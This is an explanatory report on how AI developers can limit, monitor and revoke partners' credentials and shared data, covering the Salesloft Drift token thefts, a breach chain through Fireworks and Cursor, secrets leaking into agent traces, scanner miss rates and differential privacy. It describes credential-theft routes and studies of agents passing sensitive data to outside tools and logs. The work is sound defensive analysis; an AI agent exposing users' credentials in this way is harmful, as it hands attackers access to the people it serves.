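Even with a complete list, a manager may underestimate the combined risk. In an experiment published by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel in 1973, people chose between bets on drawing coloured marbles. Tversky and Kahneman discuss it in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), their survey of common errors in estimating probabilities.

| Bet | How to win | Real chance |
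|---|---|---|
| One draw | Draw a red marble from a bag in which half are red | 50% |
| Every draw | Draw red seven times running from a bag in which 90% are red, returning the marble each time | 48% |
| At least one draw | Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag in which 10% are red, returning the marble each time | 52% |

Most people preferred the every-draw bet to the one-draw bet, and the one-draw bet to the at-least-one bet, each time choosing the lower chance of winning. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people starting from the chance of a single draw, 90% or 10%, and adjusting it too little for the number of draws. They give the example of a nuclear reactor, which may malfunction if any essential part fails. Even if each part is very reliable, the chance that at least one fails can be high, and people tend to underestimate it.

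A developer with 100 partners faces the same kind of problem. If each partner has a 2% chance of a breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach is 87%, which someone who starts from the 2% figure may struggle to believe. The experiment is only suggestive, though, because the real chances differed by just two percentage points, the participants were betting on marbles, and a security team can calculate the answer.

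The same research also predicts the opposite error, which is overestimating the chance that an attack with several steps will succeed. An attack that needs five steps, each with a 70% chance of working, succeeds only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), but someone who starts from 70% will probably expect it to succeed more often. A detailed story of how an intruder might get from a partner to a developer's most valuable secrets can therefore make that route seem too likely, even while people underestimate the chance that at least one of the many possible routes will work.

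### The case for less alarm

Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell protection. Black Kite, which sells tools for assessing suppliers, says that nearly half of breaches trace back to a third party "you don't control". But the figure is Verizon's, and it includes attacks on flawed software that the victim itself was running. In its summary of the 2026 report, TechTarget describes the entry point in these attacks as under the victim's control. Many victims could have installed an update, since organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of flaws known to be under attack. They could not always have done so in time, because Munera notes that attackers had used 29% of the flaws listed in 2025 before they were publicly disclosed. Even so, a developer that took Black Kite's description literally might spend money on supplier reviews when it should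 be updating its own software.

Many breaches also do little damage. Verizon counts a breach whenever an unauthorised person has definitely obtained data, whatever the data is worth. In ransomware attacks, criminals lock or steal data and demand money. In the 2026 figures, 69% of victims did not pay, and the median payment was $139,875. OpenAI lost contact details through Mixpanel, but no keys or conversations. A developer may greatly underestimate the number of ways into its systems and still estimate its expected loss sensibly, if most of the ones it missed lead to low-value information such as contact details. However, a long run of minor breaches is only weak evidence that the next one will be minor.

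There is therefore better evidence that the number of ways in is underestimated than that the money at stake is. The loss depends mostly on whether the overlooked routes reach a developer's most valuable assets, and a developer may keep its model weights well away from its business systems. The Cathedral test gives some, but not strong, evidence of this separation, because the researchers reached sales and staff records but not the weights. However, the account of what they didn't reach comes from Anthropic, and Cathedral says that it deliberately limited its access to data, so the test doesn't show how far a determined thief could have gone.

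Separating the weights would not protect everything of value. The Slack messages about advanced models were in a business system, where a rival might find research plans or training methods. Some weights are also stored outside the owner's machines. The intruder at Fireworks reached incomplete weights in some customers' accounts, and those customers could not have prevented this by separating their own internal systems.

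## How can a partner's credentials be limited, watched and cut off?

A developer will probably never have a complete list of the ways into its systems, but it can control the credentials it issues. It can decide what each one gives access to, where it can be used and when it expires. It can also watch how the partner uses it and disable it if something looks wrong. The developer's control depends on whose account the partner uses. It can set every limit on an account it creates for an evaluator, but an application builder with its own account chooses most of the settings, which the developer can only offer or require by contract.

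### Limits set in advance

Each partner should have an account, or a closed-off part of one such as an Anthropic workspace, that no other partner uses. According to Anthropic's *Workspaces*, a key that belongs to one workspace cannot reach files in another, and each workspace has its own usage records, rate limits and monthly spending cap. Archiving a workspace disables every key made for it in one step. This setup mostly just adds administrative work, although the default maximum of 100 workspaces would be barely enough for a developer with a hundred partners. The separation fails if a partner gets a key that works across several workspaces. Nobody can archive the default workspace, so a partner's keys created there cannot be disabled that way.

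A narrow scope limits what a thief can do with a stolen key. Setting one up takes time because somebody has to work out what the partner's program needs, and the program breaks if they leave out a permission it needs. Some keys can't be limited this way. Anthropic's *Create an Admin API key* explains that administrator keys for its developer console have no selectable scopes, so a partner that needs one administrative function would get nearly all of them.

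A key's scope can also widen after the developer issues it. In February 2026, Truffle Security reported that Google keys made for services such as Maps, which website owners often publish in their pages, could silently gain access to the Gemini API. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* describes the remedy, a new type of key tied to a named service account. Google restricts these keys to the Gemini API by default and scheduled the older type to end in September 2026. A developer should therefore retest its partners' keys whenever it launches a new service.

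Google Cloud's *Token types* lists a token that gives access only to specific objects in storage. Smaller cloud providers often offer less control. Scott Piper of the security company Wiz compared storage services at six of them, and only three could restrict a key to reading or to a single bucket, according to a summary in the newsletter tl;dr sec.

Short-lived tokens limit how long a stolen credential works. Before issuing one, the developer checks the partner's proof of identity against a rule written in advance. OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* sets a maximum lifetime of one hour. Anthropic lets the customer choose between one minute and 24 hours, with one hour as the default. In the invented example of Alder and Brook, a thief who found such a token in a day-old error report couldn't use it because it would have expired.

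An intruder who controls the partner's running program can still request new tokens. A careless rule may also accept every program in the partner's account when only one needs access. If a permanent API key remains on the partner's machine, Anthropic's software uses it instead of the short-lived token and gives no warning. The partner could therefore send a permanent key with every request while believing it had stopped using them.

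A network limit makes the server reject a valid credential that arrives from an unapproved network address. OpenAI's *IP allowlist* accepts up to 50 addresses or ranges, and changes take up to 15 minutes to apply. The list stops most thieves who use a copied key from their own computers, but not an intruder inside the partner's network, and it is awkward for partners whose addresses change. It also doesn't cover logins to the website where customers manage their accounts, so somebody with a stolen administrator's login could edit the list. Anthropic lets customers limit where people can use Claude from, but only on Enterprise plans, according to its *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting*.

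The developer can also tie access to a private key, a secret number that a computer uses to sign messages but never sends. Under OpenAI's *Mutual TLS*, the partner's computer presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key before the server considers its API key. An API key copied from a log is then useless by itself. The partner has to issue, install and replace certificates, which is a lot of work for a twelve-person company. The protection disappears if the partner keeps the private key in a file next to the API key, since a thief would copy both. OpenAI also accepts a token with any certificate that the account allows, so a thief with one machine's certificate and private key could use them with a token stolen from another.

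Rate and spending caps limit the damage when other controls fail. A developer quoted by 3DTested said that charges on a stolen Gemini key reached about $82,000 within 48 hours, at a company that normally spent $180 a month. This account relies on the victim's own post, but the amount is in line with other LLMjacking cases. In March 2026 Google introduced monthly spending caps for each project. Stephen and Babar (2026), in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, warn that a cap takes about ten minutes to stop usage and that the customer pays for anything used in the meantime. At the rate the developer reported, ten minutes of use costs about $285, so a $500 cap would have kept the loss below $800.

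A spending alert is much weaker than a hard limit. OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains that an alert sends a message while requests continue, whereas a hard limit makes requests fail. But a hard limit can also shut down the partner's own product, and someone who steals the partner's credentials can cause that deliberately by using up the allowance. This is probably why many companies choose alerts.

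Making keys expire by default ensures that forgotten keys eventually stop working. This can be inconvenient, and it can cause an outage if nobody renews a key in time. Mistral AI's *API key expiration policy* lets an administrator set a maximum lifetime for new keys, but it is off by default and does not affect existing keys, including those with no expiry date. It therefore does not cover the oldest keys, which are the most likely to be left in archives.

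By late 2026 the main providers offered most of these controls, but usually as options:

| Control | Providers that offered it | What a customer gets without changing anything |
|---|---|---|
| Separate compartments | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | One default compartment at Anthropic and Google |
| Narrow scopes | OpenAI by action, Google by service | All permissions at OpenAI, the Gemini API only at Google |
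| Short-lived tokens from the partner's identity system | Anthropic, OpenAI | A lasting key |
| Network limit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | A key that works from any address |
| Client certificate | OpenAI, and xAI on request | No certificate check |
| Hard spending cap chosen by the customer | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | At OpenAI and Google, only the provider's own usage limit |
| Maximum lifetime for all new keys | Mistral AI | No maximum |

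xAI's *mTLS Authentication* describes its certificate check as an enterprise feature. Short-lived tokens are recent too. Anthropic made them generally available on 17 June 2026, and Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) says that older keys keep working alongside them. Small partners that accept the defaults will often end up with a permanent bearer key that works from anywhere.

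### Delegated access and the Salesloft Drift thefts

Some partners get access without being sent a key, through OAuth, a standard that lets one application act in another on somebody's behalf. Suppose a sales manager wants a website's chatbot to save visitors' details in the company's customer database. The manager clicks a button in the chatbot, logs in to the database and approves a list of permissions. The database then gives the chatbot an access token, and usually also a refresh token that the chatbot can exchange for new access tokens when the old ones expire. The chatbot's maker stores both tokens. Anyone who has them, including a thief, can use them to get into the database without the manager's password or the code sent to the manager's phone.

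The tokens stolen from Drift, Salesloft's sales chatbot, were of this kind. According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, the attackers were in Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025, and some of the tokens they took connected Drift to Google Workspace and other services. The thefts from Salesforce lasted from 8 August until at least 18 August. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, and that the stolen tokens included refresh tokens. Short-lived access tokens would have given those companies little protection, because the thieves could use the refresh tokens to get new ones. OpenAI's token exchange avoids this problem by never issuing a refresh token, so the partner has to prove its identity again each time it needs a new access token.

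Approving Drift was enough to expose each of the 700 organisations. Tyler McLellan, a Google analyst quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*, said that one token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. The thieves then searched the copied data for passwords and cloud keys.

Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, was one of the victims. The thieves copied text from its customer support cases between 12 and 17 August, according to Geekflare's *Cloudflare Confirms Data Breach After Salesloft Drift Attack*. Customers had pasted passwords, logs and keys into some of these cases, although Cloudflare had not asked them to. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and found no sign that anybody had used one.

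Warnings were slow to reach Drift's customers. According to OffSeq's *OSINT*, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August, two days after the last date Google gives for the thefts. Salesloft's alert that day asked customers to reconnect the two products but did not mention that tokens had been stolen, Krebs on Security (2025) points out. Customers who followed the instructions therefore had no reason to search their Salesforce records for passwords. Cloudflare received a warning on 23 August and told its own customers on 2 September, according to BeyondMachines. Google widened its warning on 28 August to every token stored in or connected to Drift, after Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers had also compromised tokens for Drift's email product.

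Narrower permissions could have reduced the loss, since a chatbot that records new sales contacts probably doesn't need to read old support cases. Replacing the tokens regularly might also have helped. Cloudflare later adopted new rules for replacing the credentials of outside integrations, according to Decipher's *Cloudflare Details Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025). If the thieves had merely copied the tokens by June, replacing them in July would have made the copies useless by August. But McLellan's description suggests that the thieves could look up any customer's tokens. If they could still do so in August, they would have collected the new ones.

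### How much can a thief take before the cut-off?

For a key that only queries a model, a developer can calculate an upper limit on the loss:

most that a thief can take = permitted rate × time until cut-off

The developer partly controls how fast a stolen key can be used and for how long, and the key's scope determines what the queries can reach. Suppose Alder caps Brook's key at 2 million tokens a day. If a thief steals the key and Alder disables it after 3 days, the thief gets at most 6 million tokens. If nobody notices for 90 days, the maximum is 180 million.

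The difference matters for distillation. At Lambert's estimate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, 6 million tokens covers 240 to 600 exchanges, while 180 million covers 7,200 to 18,000. Researchers in Shanghai used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to train a Chinese model. A thief can get more answers from the same allowance by asking for short ones, but a cut-off after three days still keeps the collection fairly small. The limit applies to each stolen key, so a thief with keys from 50 partners can take 50 times as much.

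The rate in the formula is the permitted one, which may be far above the partner's normal use. This is a problem in practice because providers often set rate limits by the minute. A limit of 2 million tokens a day is about 1,400 a minute, and one long contract would exceed that. If Alder allows 10,000 a minute so that Brook's tool can work, a thief who uses the key around the clock can take 14.4 million tokens a day, or 43 million in three days. That is about seven times what Alder intended. A monthly spending cap helps, but a thief could use up the month's allowance in a few days, and Google Cloud's caps reset at the start of the next month, according to its *Manage spend cap budgets*. Alder would do better to count tokens by the day as well, even if it has to build the counter itself.

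A cap on volume also doesn't limit how valuable each answer is. If a key gives access to an unreleased model, a thief may learn what matters from a few hundred tokens.

The formula is of little use for a storage bucket. Suppose a bucket holds 20,000 traces of one megabyte each, and a thief downloads at 100 megabytes a second. Copying all 20 gigabytes takes 200 seconds, so disabling the key after an hour protects those traces no better than disabling it after a month. A developer could limit downloads to a few hundred traces a day, which may suit a partner who reviews records by hand, but a partner that trains models usually needs the whole set. With that partner's key, the most a thief can take is everything in the bucket on the day of the theft, plus anything added while the key still works.

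### Noticing a thief who has the right key

Many alarms detect failures, such as wrong passwords or requests for forbidden files, so a thief using valid credentials sets off few of them. Even a large download can look like normal work, because the partner may have been hired to read that data. This may be why Uber's alerts did not go off in October 2026.

A baseline records each partner's usual volume, hours, network addresses, models and types of request, so the developer can spot and investigate large departures. Suppose Brook's daily use is normally distributed, with an average of 2 million tokens and a standard deviation of 300,000. Alder sets an alarm at three standard deviations above the average, or 2.9 million tokens. A thief who doubles Brook's traffic will almost certainly trigger the alarm on the first day. One who adds only 200,000 tokens a day will trigger it on about one day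 in a hundred, and could take around 20 million tokens before the first alarm.

A lower threshold would catch the patient thief sooner but would cause more false alarms. Even at three standard deviations, a developer that watches 100 honest partners every day can expect about 49 false alarms a year if their traffic follows a normal distribution. Real traffic is less regular, so the true number would probably be higher. Combining signals helps, because a modest rise in volume from a new address at three in the morning is more suspicious than the rise alone.

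A customer cannot establish a baseline without records. Only two of the six smaller clouds in the Wiz study offered logs of who read which stored data. On the others, a customer might not be able to tell what a thief had copied, or whether the partner's first notice left anything out. Large platforms can also have gaps in their records. Google notes that requests made with its new type of Gemini key do not appear in the usage figures for the service account behind the key. Anthropic, by contrast, records each token exchange and request against a service account, which allows a separate baseline for every program a partner runs.

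A decoy credential helps a developer detect a break-in without having to decide what normal use looks like. It resembles a real key but gives no access, and nobody has a legitimate reason to use it. The developer leaves it where a thief would search, such as a shared folder or an old support case, and treats any attempt to use it as a sign of a break-in. Decoys are cheap and produce few false alarms, although a curious employee or an automated scanner may set one off.

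Decoy credentials work only if the thief tries them, and a thief who is content with the first stolen key never will. The Drift thieves searched for credentials, but Cloudflare saw no suspicious use of its 104 tokens, so a decoy among them might not have raised an alert. If decoys are placed in training data, the developer also has to remove them before a model learns them.

### Cutting a partner off

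To cut off a partner, a developer first needs a list of every credential the partner holds. The list should record who issued each credential, what it gives access to, which program uses it and how to disable it. It should also include OAuth approvals, even though no one at the developer handled a key.

Developers can easily overlook credentials they have stored with a partner, because those credentials give access to accounts elsewhere. In May 2026 an intruder got into a cloud account belonging to Braintrust, a start-up whose software monitors AI applications. Braintrust's customers had given it keys to the AI models they used. Paganini (2026) reports in *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* that Braintrust warned customers to replace those keys. Cutting off Braintrust's access would not have been enough, since a thief could use the stored keys directly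 with the model providers.

Google advises replacing a leaked key by creating a new one, updating the application, checking that it works and only then disabling the old key. This avoids an outage, but the thief keeps access until the update is finished. At Brook's rate of 2 million tokens a day, the thief could use at most about 330,000 tokens during a four-hour changeover, which Alder may accept. If the key gives access to confidential files, Alder should disable it immediately and accept the outage.

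Rehearsal makes that choice easier. David recommends practising how to cut a vendor off quickly. A developer can disable a partner's key at an agreed time, see what stops working and measure how long the replacement takes. It may find that three other programs secretly depend on the same key, or that the only person who can disable it is on holiday. It should make these discoveries on a quiet Tuesday and not during a break-in. (How soon a partner must report a breach is a matter for contracts and law.)

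An Anthropic customer can immediately stop a partner from obtaining new tokens by archiving the rule that allows it, but existing tokens remain valid until they expire, according to Anthropic's *Archive Federation Rule*. A thief could therefore keep using a stolen token for up to an hour with the default lifetime, or up to 24 hours with the maximum. Anthropic also describes tokens that nobody can revoke early, but that expire after ten minutes as a substitute for revocation.

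Certificates have a similar weakness. OpenAI does not check the public lists of certificates that issuers have revoked. If a thief copies a partner's certificate and private key, OpenAI will still accept the certificate after the issuer revokes it. To block it, the customer has to change its own OpenAI settings, which may lock out legitimate machines whose certificates come from the same source.

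After the cut-off, the developer has to replace every secret the intruder could have seen. Investigators rarely know everything an intruder has read, and the intruder can use one missed credential to restart the attack. Cursor replaced the exposed credentials it found, starting with the riskiest, and then replaced all credentials in use across its internal systems, including those with no evidence of exposure. It also asked the outside services that had issued its customers' keys to revoke them. Cursor temporarily shut down more services than the evidence required, and some of its product's features stopped working. The developer also has to make sure the intruder is out of the system where it stores the new secrets, or the intruder may get those too.

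### Which controls would have stopped the Cursor chain?

A control on credentials could have stopped the attack at any of four steps. A thief used Fireworks' key to copy a bucket of traces, used credentials in the traces to get into business tools, found a credential there that could write to the extension marketplace's store, and published altered extensions.

| Control | Link it could have broken | What would have had to be true |
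|---|---|---|
| Separate account for Fireworks | None | It would only have made the cut-off simpler |
| Narrower scope | Business tools to marketplace | The credential in Cursor's internal data could not write to the marketplace's store |
| Short-lived tokens | Fireworks to bucket | The thief copied a token, used it after it expired and could not request another |
| Network limit | Fireworks to bucket | The thief was working from outside Fireworks' network |
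| Private key | Fireworks to bucket | Fireworks kept the private key where the thief could not copy or use it |
| Caps on queries and spending | None | The thief was copying files, not querying a model |
| Expiry by default | Traces to business tools | Credentials recorded in 2025 had expired by autumn 2026 |
| Baseline of normal use | Traces to business tools | An alarm led Cursor to replace the credentials before the thief tried them |
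| Decoy credential | Traces to business tools | The thief tried the decoy early |
| Revoking Fireworks' key | Fireworks to bucket | Cursor acted before the thief copied the data |
| Replacing nearby secrets | Business tools to marketplace | Cursor finished before 29 October |

Cursor had already limited Fireworks' key to reading one bucket, so narrowing its scope further would have helped little. Limiting which networks the key could be used from looks like the best protection, and Cursor has since extended such limits across its service providers "where possible". Whether this would have stopped the thief depends on which of the two intrusions at Fireworks exposed the key. If it was the first, the thief may have used the key from elsewhere, which the limit would have blocked. If it was the second, the requests could have come from Fireworks' own development machines, which the limit might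 have allowed.

Network limits would also have helped later in the attack. If the business tools had accepted connections only from Cursor's network, the credentials in the traces might have been useless to an outsider. The marketplace's store could have accepted changes only from the machine that normally updates it. These limits would have worked even if the thief had been inside Fireworks, because neither system needed to accept connections from there.

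Making the credentials expire was harder for Cursor because other services had issued many of them to Cursor's customers, and those services and customers decided how long the credentials lasted. But Cursor controlled whether the credentials were in the bucket when it gave Fireworks the key.

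## How can internal data be shared so that a leak has a known limit?

Revoking a key does not recover data that a thief has already copied, so the developer can limit that loss only by deciding beforehand what the partner can copy. The simplest methods remove some of the data before sharing the rest. Stronger methods add noise to published results, or keep the data in place and have the partner send a program to run on it. Some methods set a firm limit on what can leak, while others only make it less likely that something important will.

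### Sharing less

Leaving data out limits a leak no matter what the attacker does, as long as the developer knows what the remaining data contains. Notion, for example, lost little when thieves took its artificial test data from Fireworks.

A developer can begin by removing fields. In agent traces, the riskiest fields are often those that nobody reads. *AgentLeak* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 100 scenarios each. The agents passed sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios and wrote it into their logs in more than 60%, yet almost none of it appeared in their final answers. Newer models may leak less. Still, a partner that needs only questions and final answers should get only those. A partner that trains coding agents also needs the tool calls, because the model has to learn from them.

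Sampling also helps. In the earlier example, a bucket of 20,000 traces had an 86% chance of containing a working credential. A random sample of 1,000 of them has about a 10% chance, and may be enough for a labelling firm that reads traces by hand. But if the developer adds a fresh sample every month and nobody deletes the old ones, the chance reaches 70% after a year.

Deletion dates prevent this build-up. If Cursor had deleted traces after 90 days, most of those it shared with Fireworks would have been gone before the theft. Developers can't rely on old secrets to stop working, since 77% of the leaked secrets from 2025 still worked when GitGuardian retested them. A deletion date limits the loss only if the partner keeps no copies of its own, which the developer usually cannot check.

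Code names protect information about unreleased work. Predictable names make it easier to guess where a model is, as outsiders reportedly did with Claude Mythos Preview. A developer could pick two words at random from a list of 10,000, which allows 100 million combinations. Giving each partner a different name would also make it harder to combine what two partners know. But a code name doesn't protect an open folder, and it no longer hides the product once a single email links the two.

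### Why agent traces carry secrets

An agent that works on a programmer's systems usually needs credentials, and these can end up in the trace, the record of what the agent saw. LangWatch's *Secrets Redaction in Coding Agent Traces*, the documentation for a monitoring product, describes typical ways this happens: a user pastes a key into a prompt, a tool reads a settings file, or an error message includes a database login.

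Leftover debugging code can also leak credentials. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do, and found security problems in 520 of them. Debugging messages accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerability patterns. A programmer testing a skill adds a line that prints a key to the screen, then forgets to remove it. The agent's software captures everything the skill prints and passes it to the model, so anyone who can question the agent may be able to get the key.

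*Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) reports that 1,059 of 230,935 real sessions with a cybersecurity agent, or 0.46%, contained at least one credential that the user had pasted in. One GitHub token appeared 1,023 times in three sessions. At a rate of 0.46%, a bucket of 20,000 traces would include about 92 with credentials, compared with two in the invented example. Users of a security tool may handle more credentials than most programmers do, but the count leaves out any credentials that the agent's tools read.

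### Redacting before storage

Redaction replaces a secret with a harmless label. It works best while the software is recording the trace, because the software still has the exact values of the credentials it gave the agent. Condukt, a library for building agents, searches each tool's output for those values before storing it in the session's history. It can remove a password such as "bluehorse7", which a scanner reading the trace a month later might classify as ordinary text. Exact matching can still miss a key that a tool prints in an encoded form, and it has no value to match if the user pasted a key without registering it.

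Late redaction also has to find every copy of a secret. Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes notes online, reports that the export feature in an agent program called Hermes left out the files known to hold secrets but included crash reports, which contained complete requests, including credentials. Foma found seven such files on its own machine. An AI agent's account of its own machine is weak evidence, but the mistake is easy to make, and Brook's key reached Cove the same way in the earlier example. Grafana's *PII and secrets redaction* advises customers to redact secrets inside their own application, before it exports any trace data.

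Ideally, credentials never reach the model. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) proposes keeping them in a vault outside the model. The agent requests an action, and a separate program adds the key and performs the action, so the trace contains no key to redact. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) considers such designs important but still a subject of research.

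### How much do secret scanners miss?

A developer has to rely on scanners to find secrets in data it has already stored. Most scanners search for patterns, such as a known prefix followed by a fixed number of characters, and some also flag strings that look random. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) tested nine scanners on public code. *IssueGuard* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) used reports of software problems, which mix prose with code and logs much as agent traces do. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) examined the code that one organisation's web applications sent to visitors' browsers.

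| Study | Scanner | Share of secrets missed |
|---|---|---|
| Basak and colleagues | Gitleaks | 12% |
| Basak and colleagues | SpectralOps | 33% |
| Basak and colleagues | TruffleHog | 48% |
| Rahman and colleagues | TruffleHog | 6% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Gitleaks | 10% |
| Gorijala | Best scanner designed for stored code | 63% |
| Gorijala | Best scanner designed for running applications | 22% |

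The rates in the first two studies are probably too low. Both test sets came from searches with 761 patterns, so they leave out any secret that none of the patterns matched. Gorijala instead had a language model and a human analyst look for secrets, and they found 194. Even running all nine scanners together would have missed 27 of these, or 13.9%. However, Gorijala built the top-scoring scanner, and the results come from one organisation that relies heavily on Microsoft's cloud.

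Small details can make scanners miss keys, as Mishra (2026) shows in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*. Gitleaks missed six of the nine types of key it normally recognises when certain common punctuation, such as a comma or closing bracket, came straight after the key. Mishra's own scanner missed keys for the email service SendGrid if they ended in a hyphen, as about one in 64 does. Mishra's first fix broke a case that the scanner had handled correctly. Other keys have no distinctive form to search for. According to tl;dr sec, some smaller cloud companies issue storage keys without a recognisable prefix.

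Human checking is not a dependable backup. Rahman and colleagues asked 50 people to check problem reports for secrets before submitting them, and 66% still submitted secrets they had missed.

Scanners also raise many false alarms. In a test by Rahman and colleagues, about half of what Gitleaks and TruffleHog flagged was harmless. False alarms are a serious nuisance for a programmer who has to check every alert, but they matter less to a developer preparing data for a partner, because deleting a harmless string usually does little damage. The developer can therefore run several scanners and delete everything any of them flags.

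Even a good scanner leaves a large collection unsafe. If 92 traces in a bucket contain credentials and the scanner misses 10%, about nine traces will still contain them. For the chance of missing any to be below 5%, the scanner would have to miss fewer than about one in 1,800, assuming one credential per trace and independent misses. Redaction makes a damaging leak less likely, but it doesn't limit what someone could access with a missed credential. Cursor has since extended secret scanning to all its code repositories and to other internal data. That should find many stored secrets, but the traces Cursor shares will still need to be deleted early.

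### Differential privacy

Some partners need only overall patterns, such as what customers use a model for. A developer can publish these using differential privacy, which means adding enough random noise to the results to limit what they reveal about any single record.

*Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* illustrates this with a survey on illegal drug use. Each person secretly flips a coin. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they flip again and say yes for heads or no for tails. A drug user therefore has a 75% chance of saying yes, and anyone else has a 25% chance. A single yes is weak evidence of drug use, but the noise averages out over many people. If 400 out of 1,000 people say yes, about 250 of those answers came from the second flip. That leaves 150 among the roughly 500 people who answered truthfully, so about 30% use drugs.

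The formal definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one record. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. In the survey, one record can change a probability by at most a factor of 75/25 = 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Delta (δ) allows for a small probability that the limit fails. People often set δ below one divided by the number of records, according to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

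Suppose an attacker is 50% sure that a particular conversation is in a dataset, or odds of 1 to 1. If δ is zero, each release can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. When a developer publishes several results from the same data, the epsilons and the deltas each add up.

| Releases at ε = 1 | Total ε | Attacker's highest odds | Attacker's highest certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
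| 2 | 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 5 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |

A developer therefore needs one running total for all its partners, since they may pool their data or lose it to the same thief. Adding the ε values can overstate the total when there are many small releases. For 100 releases at ε = 0.05 each, the sum is 5, but a tighter formula in Ponomareva and colleagues' paper gives about 2.7 if the developer accepts a δ of one in 100,000.

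Ponomareva and colleagues call values of ε below ten reasonable and those below one strong. At ε = 10, however, the attacker who started at 50% could in theory become more than 99.99% certain, which seems like little protection. These limits hold even for an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset, and most attackers know much less. The limit also depends on how strongly the attacker suspected the fact beforehand. At ε = 5, a suspicion of 10% can rise to 94%, but a suspicion of one in a million can't rise above about 0.015%. *Beyond the Worst Case* (2025) proves similar limits for other kinds of attack, based on the attacker's chance of success before seeing the release. A moderate ε may therefore be adequate against a stranger, but not against a partner that already knows most of the data.

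Google has used a very small ε in practice. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) describes 2.1 million conversations with Google's image tools, though no one viewed a user's image or prompt. The total ε was at most 0.04 and δ was zero, so an attacker who began 50% confident in a guess could become at most 51% confident. But the noise prevented precise comparisons of the language people used for different purposes.

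That guarantee covers one conversation. If somebody had 100 conversations in the sample, that person's total ε could be as high as 4, which would let the attacker's confidence rise from 50% to 98%. The developer has to decide whether to protect each conversation, user or client company. Protecting larger units requires more data. Ponomareva and colleagues say that leading methods for fine-tuning a language model with differential privacy typically need at least tens of thousands of units, so a dataset from 100 client companies would be far too small to protect each company.

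Tucker-Ray and colleagues used a system called Urania, whose privacy guarantee comes from the noise in its calculations and holds even if a language model does a poor job of removing private details. Anthropic's older system, Clio, relies on a language model to remove those details as it summarises conversations. *Urania* (2025) points out that Clio's guarantee is hard to state formally because it depends on how well the model does this. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker can extract private information from summaries like Clio's.

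A developer can also use differential privacy to generate artificial records. The partner can then analyse or train on them as often as it likes without adding to the total ε, as long as nobody uses the original records again. Without this protection, the model that generates the artificial records may repeat passages it has memorised from the real ones. NIST has published guidelines for judging vendors' claims about differential privacy. A vendor should be able to state the total ε and δ, the unit they protect and how many releases they cover.

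Differential privacy keeps results nearly the same whether or not any one record is included, so it does not protect a training method that shapes many records. If thousands of labelled examples follow the same instructions, the published patterns can still reveal those instructions. Differential privacy is also no use for sharing a single secret document, because a partner that needs to read the document would learn almost nothing about it from the results.

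Rewriting the data may help to hide a method. In *RedAct*, Xu, He and Fung (2026) removed key details such as formulas and thresholds from agents' traces but kept the evidence an auditor would need. Given the raw traces, methods that learn from traces scored 44.7% to 67.1% on a measure of how much of the original agent's skill they had acquired. With the rewritten traces, they did worse than they would have with no access to the skill. This is encouraging, but the test covered only particular learning methods, and a better one might recover more.

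### Bringing the computation to the data

A developer can also keep the data in-house and let the partner work on it there. For a confidential document, this may be as simple as a reading room. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries routinely use on-site document rooms, escorts and staff screening. A visitor can still remember or write down what they read, but cannot leave with 20,000 files.

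A data clean room does something similar for statistics. The partner submits queries to a shared system, often one run by a cloud company, and gets back only totals for groups that meet a minimum size. A minimum size alone is not enough. If it is 50, a partner can ask for the total for 51 customers, then for the same group without one of them, and subtract to find that customer's value. Adding noise under differential privacy limits what the subtraction reveals. Tucker-Ray and colleagues used both protections, dropping groups of fewer than 50 conversations and adding noise.

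Sometimes the partner's program is secret too. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read it. Suppose Alder wants a firm called Dale to grade 20,000 traces. Alder won't hand over the traces, and Dale won't hand over the details of its grading program. A session could run as follows:

1. Alder and Dale agree on a small program that will control the enclave. It will load Dale's grader, block its access to the internet and let out only one grade per trace. Both firms calculate the program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
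2. The computer loads the program into an enclave. The processor calculates the hash of what it has loaded and signs it with a private key built into the chip. The signed message also contains a public key that belongs to this enclave.
3. Alder and Dale each check the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compare the hash with the one they agreed. This check is called remote attestation. If either hash differs, they stop.
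4. Alder encrypts the traces with the enclave's public key and sends them. Dale does the same with its grader. Only the enclave can decrypt either.
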